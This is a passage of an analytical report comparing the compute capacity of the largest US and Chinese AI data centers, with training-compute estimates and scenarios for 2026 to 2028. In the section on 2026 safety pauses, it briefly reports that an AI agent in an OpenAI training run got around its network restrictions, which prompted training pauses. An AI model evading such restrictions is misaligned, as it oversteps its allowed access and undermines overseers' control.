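Chips from different makers are also hard to combine in one training job, because each has its own software and network. Alibaba and China Telecom opened a center in Shaoguan, Guangdong, with 10,000 of Alibaba's Zhenwu chips, according to Quartz (2026). According to Global Times, JD Cloud and the chipmaker Moore Threads plan a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, which would be large by Chinese standards if they install them all. Both projects add to China's total capacity but not to its largest site.

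Beijing is now trying to concentrate computing power. It is drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centers, with at least 80% of the technology from Chinese suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware. At Ulanqab's estimated cost per H100e, the money would buy about 4.3 million H100e, close to what Meta plans for Hyperion alone. Blackridge Research lists eight hubs for the network, so an even split would give each about 540,000 H100e around 2031, and probably more if chip prices fall.

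### How large the biggest domestic site could be

The table gives a range for the size of the largest single site in mainland China at the end of each year. The figures depend mostly on how many chips one owner can obtain.

| Year-end | Low (H100e) | Central (H100e) | High (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 95,000 | 125,000 | 175,000 |
| 2027 | 150,000 | 250,000 | 400,000 |
| 2028 | 200,000 | 450,000 | 700,000 |

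The central figure for 2026 is the size of Ulanqab with its four open buildings. It would reach the high figure if Building 9 opened in December with a full set of 910Cs. The low figure applies if Ulanqab's racks are only 76% full, as in the Horinger district, and Huawei's Building 2 opens late.

For 2027, the central figure assumes that VNET opens all nine buildings on time and its tenant fills the new ones with Ascend 950s. The high figure is Epoch AI's projection of 388,000, rounded up. To reach it without more 910Cs, the tenant would need either about 265,000 Ascend 960DTs, nearly as many as the supply of Chinese memory would allow that year, or a large supply of Nvidia chips. If few new chips reach Ulanqab, Wuhu would probably be the largest site, at about 150,000.

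The 2028 estimates are less certain because the new campuses could open by then. Reaching the central figure would take about 325,000 H100e of new chips at one site, or 6% to 8% of what China is likely to make from 2026 through 2028. Horinger's 11% share of the 910Cs suggests that one owner can get that much. Ulanqab could reach 450,000 with better chips and the two buildings planned after the first nine. DeepSeek could also reach 450,000 with most of its gigawatt running, although its current order is for inference. The low figure assumes that all nine Ulanqab buildings are open, with 950s in the new ones, but that only 76% of the racks are in use.

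The high figure for 2028 corresponds to a gigawatt of IT power filled with chips about as efficient as the H200. Filling it with Chinese chips would take around 15% of China's AI chip output over three years. A sale of three million H200s, which McGuire considered for the CFR, could raise the total, but current US licenses allow far fewer.

These ranges don't account for Epoch AI's usual error in estimating power, a factor of about 1.4, or the possibility that analysts have missed a larger site. A missed site is less likely than one might infer from the number of announcements. A hidden site of 300,000 H100e would need about 400,000 910Cs, more than a third of all those Huawei will have made by the end of 2026, and its cooling equipment would be visible from orbit.

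## How much of a cluster goes into one training run

The compute a developer puts into a training run depends on how many chips work on it, how much of their speed the job achieves and how long the job lasts:

training compute = number of H100e × 10¹⁵ operations per second × utilisation × seconds

The result is in FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations. The H100e is based on 8-bit speed, but an H100 is half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the 16-bit speed unless a developer says it trained in 8-bit. For pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, they assume utilisation of 15% to 35% on Nvidia's H800. That chip has the H100's peak speed but slower memory and links, so 35% is reasonable for a well-run cluster of better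 chips.

Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds. If SpaceXAI gave the whole of Colossus 2 to one job for that long, the run would come to

1,475,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The same calculation gives about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Ulanqab, the largest known site in China, with 123,000 H100e. Ulanqab would need almost three years to do as much computation as Colossus 2 does in 90 days.

Training in 8-bit could double the figure for Colossus 2. It would help Ulanqab less. Epoch AI assumes that Ulanqab uses Ascend 910C chips, which have no native support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026).

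### Compute estimates for actual models

Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Colossus 1 had about 200,000 H100e in early 2025. By the formula, it would have needed 83 days for this run at 35% utilisation, which is plausible.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. On that trend, the largest run at the end of November 2026 would use about 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take all of Colossus 2 about 105 days. Nobody outside the companies knows whether such a run has happened. There seem to be no published estimates of training compute for the closed US models of 2026, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

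Outsiders can estimate some Chinese models because their developers publish more. Cunningham multiplies the number of training tokens (short pieces of text) by six times the number of parameters that work on each token. LongCat 2.0, by the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters but is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each token through only a small part of the network, on average about 48 billion parameters. Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens:

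6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

For Moonshot's Kimi K3, which activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, Cunningham used LongCat's token count because Moonshot hasn't disclosed its own. The table converts the estimates to running time, assuming that each site runs only that training job, at 35% utilisation.

| Model | Estimated FLOP | Time on all of Colossus 2 | Time on all of Ulanqab |
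|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 11 days | 134 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, 2026) | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 13 hours | 6.5 days |
| LongCat 2.0 (Meituan, 2026) | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 5 hours | 2.7 days |

The Chinese figures cover only pre-training, and the shortcut formula leaves out some of the computation, so Grok 4 probably used less than twenty times as much compute as Kimi K3. Even so, Ulanqab could pre-train a model like Kimi K3 in a few weeks at a utilisation well below 35%, so the size of the largest Chinese site doesn't seem to limit Chinese models today. It would limit them if Chinese developers tried to match a run of 10²⁷ FLOP or more.

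### Tenants on the same site

SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and Cursor, which SpaceX has bought. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* (2026) reports from SpaceX's prospectus that Anthropic agreed in May to rent about 325,000 Nvidia processors across the two Colossus sites. These include all of the more than 220,000 processors at Colossus 1, which leaves roughly 105,000 at Colossus 2. At 2.5 H100e each, those would be about 18% of Colossus 2's capacity in November. SpaceX warns in the prospectus that it has to balance such customers against its own work, including training Grok 5 at Colossus 2.

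Anthropic has since rented more capacity and expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all of it arrives in December, up from $1.25 billion under the May contract (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Google pays SpaceX a further $920 million a month from October (IBTimes UK, *Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them*, 2026). At the May contract's price per H100e, these payments would rent about 1.74 million H100e, almost all the capacity at both Colossus sites. SpaceXAI still trains its own models, so the newer capacity probably costs more per H100e or is partly elsewhere.

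Renting out chips doesn't always take them away from training. IBTimes UK reports that Colossus used less than half of its computing capacity in 2025, and SpaceX describes the Anthropic deal as a way to earn money from unused capacity. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, so SpaceXAI could take back all of Anthropic's share by about the end of June 2027.

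### Experiments, training and customers

Even a laboratory with a site to itself divides the chips among several kinds of work. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to its stock-market filing. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of that, or at most 27%. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66%, with free access to Claude accounting for the rest. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

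Most of the research share goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu compared three companies' research spending with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models:

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
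| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share is high largely because of one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost is very uncertain. Without it, the share is about 12%. Denain and Wu also point out that they measured shares of spending. Final runs account for a higher share of the computation performed, because experiments waste more chip time.

These shares are averages over a year, but a final run uses its compute within a few months. Suppose a laboratory uses half its compute for research and a tenth of that for final runs, roughly as OpenAI does. Final runs then take 5% of the year's compute. If all of that went to one 90-day run, the run would occupy about 20% of the fleet while it lasted (5% × 365 ÷ 90). The same calculation with Anthropic's research share and MiniMax's final-run share gives about 60%.

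Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, based mainly on the 1.9 GW of capacity that OpenAI disclosed. A separate calculation from cloud spending gave 1.64 million. A fifth of the 1.74 million is about 350,000 H100e, roughly a third of what Abilene has now. By this estimate, OpenAI could run a final training job much larger than its 2025 average on Abilene alone, but only by cutting back on experiments or service to customers.

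The share of chips held at the largest site differed between laboratories. Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025, and 471,000 of them (40%) were at New Carlisle. OpenAI had about 15% of its fleet at Abilene, where two buildings were running.

Chinese laboratories face the same choices with far fewer chips. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Serving users also takes up chips that could be used for training. Cunningham infers from DeepSeek's revenue and prices that its paying customers use 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. He estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips could supply 11 to 17 trillion if they mostly ran DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash model, and much less with the larger V4 Pro. DeepSeek has ordered 160,000 Ascend 950DTs and reportedly plans to use them for inference,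 so its largest new cluster may add nothing to its next pre-training run.

Reinforcement learning counts as training, but much of it looks more like inference. A model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts it to favor the attempts that scored well. Generating the attempts takes most of the time, and independent copies of the model can do it on separate machines. Denain and Wu assume that chips achieve only 5% to 20% of their peak speed in this stage, and the appendix to their article uses 1% to 10%. A cluster therefore performs far fewer FLOP in a month of reinforcement learning than in a month of pre-training.

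### The safety pauses of 2026

US laboratories also ran less training than planned on some clusters in 2026 because they were worried about what their models might do. OpenAI kept its largest planned frontier run on hold until August 28 and paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In September, after an agent in a training run got around network restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-use training of its most capable models. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

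A two-week stop in a 90-day window would cut the Colossus 2 estimate from 4.0 × 10²⁷ to about 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A company can avoid the loss by running the job two weeks longer, and it can use the idle chips to serve customers during the stop. Such pauses therefore delay models more than they reduce their training compute, unless they last for months.

### Why large clusters fall short of their peak speed

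Blablová and Rahman cite tests in which Nvidia's H100 reaches only 70% to 75% of its peak speed in 16-bit matrix multiplication, the simplest part of the work. A real training run achieves about half of that. In each step of pre-training, every chip calculates how the model's parameters should change, sends its results to other chips and waits for theirs, so one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others. Developers regularly save a copy of the model so they can restart after a failure, but saving and restarting both take time.

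Failures become more frequent as the cluster grows. Shenzhen opened a cluster of about 14,000 Ascend 910Cs in March 2026. Its operators report a daily failure rate of 0.3 per thousand for the first phase, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *Shenzhen launches China's first full-stack domestic 14,000P AI cluster* (2026). If that rate is per chip, the full cluster would have about four failures a day, and Ulanqab, with about 160,000 chips, would have about 50, or one every half hour. The operators also claim that the cluster trained a Huawei model with 93% linearity, meaning that it kept 93% of the ideal speedup as they added chips. Nobody has independently verified these figures. High linearity is also compatible with low utilisation, because it measures speedup relative to a smaller run that may itself have been inefficient.

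Huawei reported about 30% utilisation when it trained its Pangu Ultra model on roughly 6,000 Ascend chips. For a larger cluster, Cunningham assumes that failures, restarts and communication delays leave 40% to 75% of the time for productive work. Multiplying the two gives an effective utilisation of 12% to 22%. At those rates, a 90-day run at Ulanqab would produce 1.1 to 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well below the 3.3 × 10²⁶ calculated at 35%.

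Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers eight to ten times as much training performance as an Ascend 910C or 950DT. Measured in H100e, it is only 3.3 times as powerful as the 910C and five times as powerful as the 950DT, so the H100e count would overstate the 910C by a factor of 2.4 to 3 and the 950DT by a factor of 1.6 to 2. These factors are rough because he had not yet published the details of his model, and the main measurement behind it is Huawei's 30%.

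Software accounts for part of the difference. Developers have built on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, for more than 15 years, and the main machine-learning tools support it well. Huawei introduced its equivalent, CANN, in 2019. In mid-2025, Blablová and Rahman reported that developers complained of frequent crashes and poor documentation, and that Huawei was sending engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help convert their code. A year later, Cunningham still listed compiler problems, unstable communication and errors in low-precision arithmetic as risks. Huawei says it has since cut daily training failures by 70% and raised utilisation 1.5 times, but it doesn't give the starting level of either.

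### Huawei's linked systems

Huawei tries to reduce the communication problem by connecting far more chips directly than Nvidia does. Its CloudMatrix 384 links each of 384 Ascend 910Cs to all the others at high speed, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 processors. A model spread over many chips can then more often stay inside one system and avoid the slower network between systems.

The specifications in Liao, in *Huawei's Interconnect Bet*, allow a comparison:

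| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit speed (10¹⁵ operations per second) | 300 | 180 |
| Total link bandwidth (Gb/s) | 1,075,200 | 518,400 |
| Link bandwidth per chip (Gb/s) | 2,800 | 7,200 |
| Link bandwidth per 10¹⁵ operations per second (Gb/s) | 3,580 | 2,880 |

Each Huawei chip has less than 40% of the link bandwidth of an Nvidia chip, but about a quarter more bandwidth relative to its computing power. The links inside CloudMatrix are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for low utilisation on Ascend chips.

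The drawback is complexity, because CloudMatrix needs 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back, and each one can fail. Patel and colleagues say Nvidia announced a similar design with 256 H100s in 2022 but dropped it because the transceivers made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. They still judged Huawei's design for linking chips to be a generation ahead of Nvidia's products in April 2025.

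The Atlas 950 SuperPoD extends the approach to 8,192 chips. Huawei gives its total link bandwidth as 16 PB/s, or about 2 TB/s per chip. That is more than five times the bandwidth per chip in CloudMatrix, if Huawei counts bandwidth the same way for both. Liao argues that such systems matter more than single-chip comparisons, but he also calls the approach unproven for frontier training. A run on 50,000 chips would need at least seven SuperPoDs, and the connections between them would again be slower than those inside them.

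### What Chinese developers have trained on Chinese chips

Chinese companies have mostly trained on Nvidia hardware. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western chips. iFlytek's Spark 3.5, released in January 2024, was the first model reportedly trained only on Chinese hardware. Huawei's disclosed training runs used several thousand chips at most.

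Meituan has made the strongest claim so far, saying it did the whole LongCat 2.0 run, including pre-training, on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. It hasn't named the chip but says each one has less memory than an H800, which has 80 GB. Cunningham concludes that the chip is probably Huawei's older Ascend 910B, which has 64 GB, or something similar. He estimates that the run took about 1.7 million chip-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips, and finds this consistent with Meituan's report. By Blablová and Rahman's figures, a 910B has about 38% of an H100's speed, so 50,000 of them would equal about 19,000 H100e.

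Meituan says it made up for weak chips by grouping the machines into sets of up to 48 with fast links, which raised pre-training speed by about 30%, and by storing common word patterns in memory to save calculation. It also says it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model, but nobody outside the company can check this, and it hasn't disclosed the run's actual duration, utilisation or failure rate. LongCat performs about as well as smaller models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The run is good evidence that a Chinese company can complete pre-training of this size on Chinese chips, but weak evidence about a run 50 or 100 times larger.

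DeepSeek probably used Huawei's Ascend chips only for the later stages of training V4. Reuters reported that DeepSeek did some of the training on Huawei's chips, and Huawei did not specify which part. In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he equated with 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Cunningham calculates that this many chips could handle DeepSeek's current inference and much of its post-training, the refinement of a model after pre-training. He sees no proof that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on them, and thinks that DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

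The claims about Z.ai are harder to assess. China AI Dispatch's *The Dark Pool* (2026) states that the company trained GLM-5.1 on 100,000 Ascend 910Bs but gives no evidence. That would be a third of the roughly 300,000 910Bs in Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's memory use, although the dies Huawei obtained from TSMC could have been used to make as many as 800,000. Z.ai's researchers made a more modest claim in the technical paper for the earlier GLM-5, writing that they had adapted the model to chips from Huawei, Cambricon and Baidu, according to Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*. A developer can adapt a finished model to run on chips that weren't used to train it.

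Chinese developers could probably do more on domestic hardware than they have shown. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model like Kimi K3 in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146, while the same number of GB300s would take about five days. He thinks the final run uses a fifth or less of the project's total compute. A mostly domestic project on this scale would therefore need 50,000 to 100,000 chips for much of a year. That is 25,000 to 50,000 H100e, less than half the size of Ulanqab, but the developer would have to withhold those chips from its customers.

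### Training one model at several sites

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of optical fiber. A signal crosses a 100-meter hall in half a microsecond, but needs at least 5.5 milliseconds to travel the roughly 1,100 km between Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Georgia and Wisconsin. That delay is too long for chips that work on the same small piece of a calculation. Developers can instead keep a full copy of the model at each site, train each copy on different data, and combine the results after every step or every few steps.

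At one byte per parameter, the combined results for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters come to 1.6 TB, which takes 1.3 seconds to send at 10 terabits per second and 13 seconds at 1 terabit per second. The sites also have to run at similar speeds, or the faster one will wait. Sending results less often reduces the traffic, but the sites' copies of the model diverge and may learn less from the same amount of compute.

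American companies have gone furthest in training across several data centers. Google does this, and Microsoft has a dedicated link between its Fairwater sites, but neither has published how much compute it loses. SpaceX had less success. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. Colossus 2 is in the same city, so distance was probably not the main problem. Colossus 1 contains three older types of Nvidia processor, while Colossus 2 was built around newer ones.

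No Chinese developer seems to have disclosed a large pre-training run across distant sites. Cunningham describes Chinese software that assigns separate jobs to different makers' chips, but finds little public evidence of anyone training a single model on a mix of those chips.

Training across sites should in principle help the country with smaller sites more, because a developer can use several modest campuses instead of one huge one, but the available sites give less support to that idea. The table adds up the capacity that some owners or users could combine, using the November figures and assuming that Amazon's Madison expansion opened on time.

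| Owner or user | Sites | Largest site alone (H100e) | Combined (H100e) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | New Carlisle, Madison, Ridgeland | 818,000 | 1,500,000 | 1.8 times |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Fairwater Atlanta and Wisconsin | 769,000 | 1,215,000 | 1.6 times |
| Huawei | Horinger and Wuhu | 81,000 | 160,000 | 2.0 times |
| Three Chinese owners together | All four measured sites | 123,000 | 320,000 | 2.6 times |

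Linking sites would roughly double what Huawei has at Horinger, but the total would be only 30% larger than Ulanqab. Reaching 320,000 H100e would require rival companies to pool different types of chips, since Alibaba's site uses Nvidia H20s and the others use Ascends. Anthropic would gain about 680,000 H100e from linking its sites, more than five times the whole of Ulanqab.

A Chinese company with Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Ascends at home would face an even worse mismatch than SpaceX did. It could more easily divide the work by stage, pre-training on the rented Nvidia cluster and using its scattered Ascends to generate answers for reinforcement learning, which needs little communication between sites. This would make use of China's many small clusters, but the size of the pre-training run would still depend on the largest group of matching chips that one company can get.

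## The ratio in 2026, 2027 and 2028

At the end of November 2026, the largest US site, Colossus 2, had about 12 times the computing power of Ulanqab, the largest known site in mainland China. On Epoch AI's published schedules, the ratio would fall to about 5 in September 2027 and rise to about 11 in January 2028. Those schedules include little allowance for construction delays in the US or chip shortages in China. With both taken into account, the most likely ratios are 12 to 1 at the end of 2026, 8 to 1 at the end of 2027 and 9 to 1 at the end of 2028.

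### The largest site on each side

The table compares the record holders at eight dates, and the figures from September 2027 on are projections. Because the foreign memory for the 910C is running out, the last column assumes that Ulanqab's new buildings get Ascend 950s, which would bring the campus to 258,000 H100e.

| Date | Largest US site | US H100e | Ulanqab H100e | Ratio | Ratio with Ascend 950s |
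|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 388,000 | 21,000 | 18 | – |
| Dec 2025 | New Carlisle | 471,000 | 123,000 | 3.8 | – |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 123,000 | 9.0 | – |
| Nov 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 123,000 | 12.0 | – |
| Sept 2027 | Colossus 2 | 1,824,000 | 388,000 | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| Nov 2027 | Cedar Rapids | 2,251,000 | 388,000 | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| Jan 2028 | Hyperion | 4,143,000 | 388,000 | 10.7 | 16.1 |
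| May 2028 | Fairwater Wisconsin | 4,528,000 | 388,000 | 11.7 | 17.6 |

The ratio swings because both countries add capacity in large steps at different times. Ulanqab grew almost sixfold when three buildings opened in late 2025, then stopped growing while the US record tripled. The ratio will probably rise again before it falls. When Colossus 2 reaches its next stage in February 2027, the ratio would be about 15 if Ulanqab has not grown, or about 10 if one more building has opened there.

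After that stage, no new American site should take the record until October 2027, and in the meantime Ulanqab could triple. The American lead would then recover because of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Between September 2027 and January 2028, the compute ratio between the largest US site and Ulanqab would more than double, while the ratio of their IT power would barely change, from 2.2 to 2.3. Using Epoch AI's June estimate of 3.7 million H100e for Hyperion, the compute ratio in January would be 9.5.

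The 18 to 1 ratio in October 2025 probably exaggerates the gap. The Federal Reserve (2026), whose staff charted AI clusters through July 2025 using Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. An older, unconfirmed Chinese cluster could have been larger than Ulanqab's first building.

At the end of each year, the central estimates for the two countries give these ratios:

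| Year-end | Largest US site (H100e) | Largest Chinese site (H100e) | Ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1,475,000 | 123,000 | 12 | 7–21 |
| 2027 | 2,000,000 | 250,000 | 8 | 4–16 |
| 2028 | 4,100,000 | 450,000 | 9 | 4–24 |

The ranges reflect both uncertainty about what will open and Epoch AI's usual error in estimating a site's size, which is a factor of 1.3 for US sites and 1.5 for Chinese ones. The calculation treats these errors as independent and adds them on a logarithmic scale. If the same mistake, such as a flaw in the cooling model, affected both countries' sites, the real range would be narrower.

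Even Fairwater Atlanta, the smallest of the five leading US sites, has more than six times Ulanqab's computing power. Together the five have about 15 times as much as the four Chinese sites that Epoch AI has measured.

### Other ways to compare the same two sites

The gap is smaller when measured in chips or megawatts than in H100e. The table compares Colossus 2 and Ulanqab in November 2026 by several measures.

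| Measure | Colossus 2 | Ulanqab | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 584,000 | 162,000 | 3.6 |
| IT power (MW) | 1,246 | 221 | 5.6 |
| Total memory bandwidth (million TB/s) | 4.7 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Peak 8-bit speed (H100e) | 1,475,000 | 123,000 | 12 |
| Training speed, if Ascends reach half of Nvidia's utilisation | – | – | 24 |

Colossus 2 has 3.6 times as many chips as Ulanqab, and each is about 3.3 times as fast, which gives the ratio of 12. Ulanqab is somewhat closer to Colossus 2 in running finished models than in training, because memory bandwidth matters most for running them.

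Chip counts will become more misleading as Huawei moves to the 950. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) describes DeepSeek's order as potentially one of the largest known clusters of Huawei accelerators. The cluster would have as many chips as Ulanqab but only about two thirds of the computing power.

### Annual chip output

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026, about twice the ratio between the largest sites. The ratio between sites is smaller mainly because China concentrates more of its chips in one place. Colossus 2 added about 1.2 million H100e during 2026, about 5% of Nvidia's output for the year. Ulanqab's 162,000 chips are more than a quarter of all the 910Cs that Huawei had made by the end of 2025. If Huawei's best customer received only 5% of Huawei's 2026 output, its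 site would have 44,000 H100e, and Colossus 2 would be 33 times as large.

| Ratio of annual output | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia to Huawei, all memory sources | 25 | 40–60 | 55–70 |
| Nvidia to Huawei, Chinese HBM only | about 200 | about 140 | about 100 |
| Nvidia to all Chinese chipmakers | 21 | 30–45 | 40–50 |

This table uses Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's output, 23 million H100e in 2026 and about 100 million in 2028. The 2027 figure, 48 million, is their geometric midpoint. The comparison is an imperfect measure of the two countries because Nvidia sells worldwide and Google and Amazon also design their own chips.

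The output ratio including all memory sources roughly doubles by 2028, while the site ratio stays near 8 or 9. Worldwide, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, but Huawei's output may hardly grow in 2027. A country with few chips can still fill one large site if it gives that site priority. The central estimates for 2027 and 2028 assume that the owner of China's largest site receives about an eighth of Huawei's output each year. If Huawei's chips were spread more evenly among customers, the site ratio would move toward the output ratio.

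### Company fleets

Company fleets fall between these two measures. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All Chinese companies combined owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American cloud companies, and their share had been falling. About 20 million H100e had been sold by then, so the five American companies had about 14 million and the Chinese companies about 1 million.

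The best clue to the size of the largest single fleet is a comparison with xAI, which owned about 550,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that this was between a seventh and a quarter of the Nvidia compute held by each of the four biggest cloud companies, so the largest of them had about 3.9 million H100e in Nvidia chips alone.

There is no comparable breakdown for Chinese companies. If the largest owned a quarter to a third of the Chinese total, it had about 260,000 to 350,000 H100e. Smuggled chips would raise that figure. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the largest Chinese owner also held a quarter to a third of the median estimate, it had 430,000 to 570,000 H100e in total. Across both cases, the largest US fleet was 7 to 15 times the size of the largest Chinese fleet.

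Customs records show a similar ratio for the two countries as a whole, about 7 to 1. Since 2022, the United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%, including the chips it makes itself. Adding the median smuggling estimate to Chinese companies' recorded 5% gives about 8%, which roughly agrees with the 10% from customs records.

Fleet figures are a weaker measure of what laboratories can use. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than all Chinese companies officially owned. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100e then running worldwide. Chinese laboratories also rent chips abroad, which Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes because it covers only hardware physically moved into China.

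### Scenarios

The table recalculates the year-end site ratio under different assumptions. Each row changes one thing and keeps the central estimate for everything else.

| Scenario | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| New US sites on schedule | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| New US sites six months late | 12 | 7 | 10 |
| New US sites twelve months late | 12 | 6 | 5 |
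| Huawei limited to Chinese HBM | 12 | 11 | 14 |
| 600,000 H200s at one Chinese site | 2.5 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| DayOne Nusajaya counted as Chinese | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.0 |
| Ascend utilisation half of Nvidia's | 24 | 16 | 18 |

**Late American sites.** A delay can't affect the 2026 ratio, because Colossus 2 is already running. It has a small effect in 2027, because Colossus 2 would remain the largest site, at 1,824,000 H100e if its next stage opens and 1,475,000 if that stage also slips by a year. A one-year delay matters most at the end of 2028, because it would push Hyperion, Fairwater Wisconsin and Stargate New Mexico into 2029. Cedar Rapids would then be the largest site, with 2,251,000 H100e, unless part of Hyperion opened first. The six-month case gives a higher 2028 ratio than the central estimate because Fairwater Wisconsin could still open in November 2028, though that schedule already requires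 unusually fast construction.

Chinese sites can be late too. According to Epoch AI, VNET took about a year from land clearing to operation for each of the eastern buildings at Ulanqab, but is on track to take about two years for the western ones. If sites in both countries were delayed by similar amounts, the ratio would change less than the table suggests.

The Chinese-memory-only scenario assumes that the largest Chinese site keeps its present 123,000 H100e and adds 11% of the chips that Huawei makes with Chinese HBM. The 11% figure is Horinger's share of the 910Cs. The site would reach about 175,000 H100e at the end of 2027 and 285,000 a year later. The ratio would rise above its present level by the end of 2028, even though China's memory output is growing quickly.

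The large H200 purchase scenario assumes that one company buys all 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong and installs them at one site. They would need about 840 MW of IT power, more than Epoch AI projects for any Chinese site it has measured. The 2026 figure therefore reflects the chips' potential, not a cluster that could be running by the end of December. Obeying both US and Chinese rules would also leave the company with nowhere to install the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reported that US rules required Chinese buyers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to overseas operations.

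In the much larger sale that McGuire considered, Nvidia would supply 3 million H200s in 2026 and another 4.5 million in 2027, giving each of the four buyers about 1.9 million. If one company put all its chips in one site, that site would have almost as much computing power as the largest US site at the end of 2027. This is the only scenario that brings the ratio close to 1 to 1, but current US licenses allow only a small fraction of that many chips.

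**An offshore cluster.** If one Chinese laboratory rented all 584,000 H100e at DayOne Nusajaya, in Malaysia, the 2026 ratio would be 2.5 to 1. With the lower estimate of 320,000 H100e, it would be 4.6 to 1. Any Chinese tenants could lose access to the chips in 2027 under the US rule on remote access. The US also has large offshore projects. In June, Epoch AI projected that Stargate UAE, a site for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates, would reach 2 million H100e in January 2028. Counting it would not change the ratio, because Hyperion would be larger.

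**Poor Ascend utilisation.** If Ascend chips achieve half of Nvidia's utilisation in training, each year's ratio doubles. Cunningham's comparison of the chips suggests the penalty could be even larger for the 910C. The H200 and Nusajaya scenarios avoid this penalty because they give Chinese developers Nvidia hardware.

In 2026 and 2027, the ratio depends most on whether China has access to Nvidia chips. Access would cut the ratio by a factor of almost 5 in 2026 and about 2.4 in 2027. By the end of 2028, the same chips would lower it by only about a quarter, because the American sites will have Rubin chips. The ratio then depends most on utilisation, closely followed by whether the American sites are delayed by a year.

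If Colossus 2 were still at its present size at the end of 2027 and one Chinese laboratory had all of Nusajaya, the ratio would be 2.5. If China had only domestically made memory and Ascends reached half of Nvidia's utilisation, the ratio would be about 23.

### From sites to training runs

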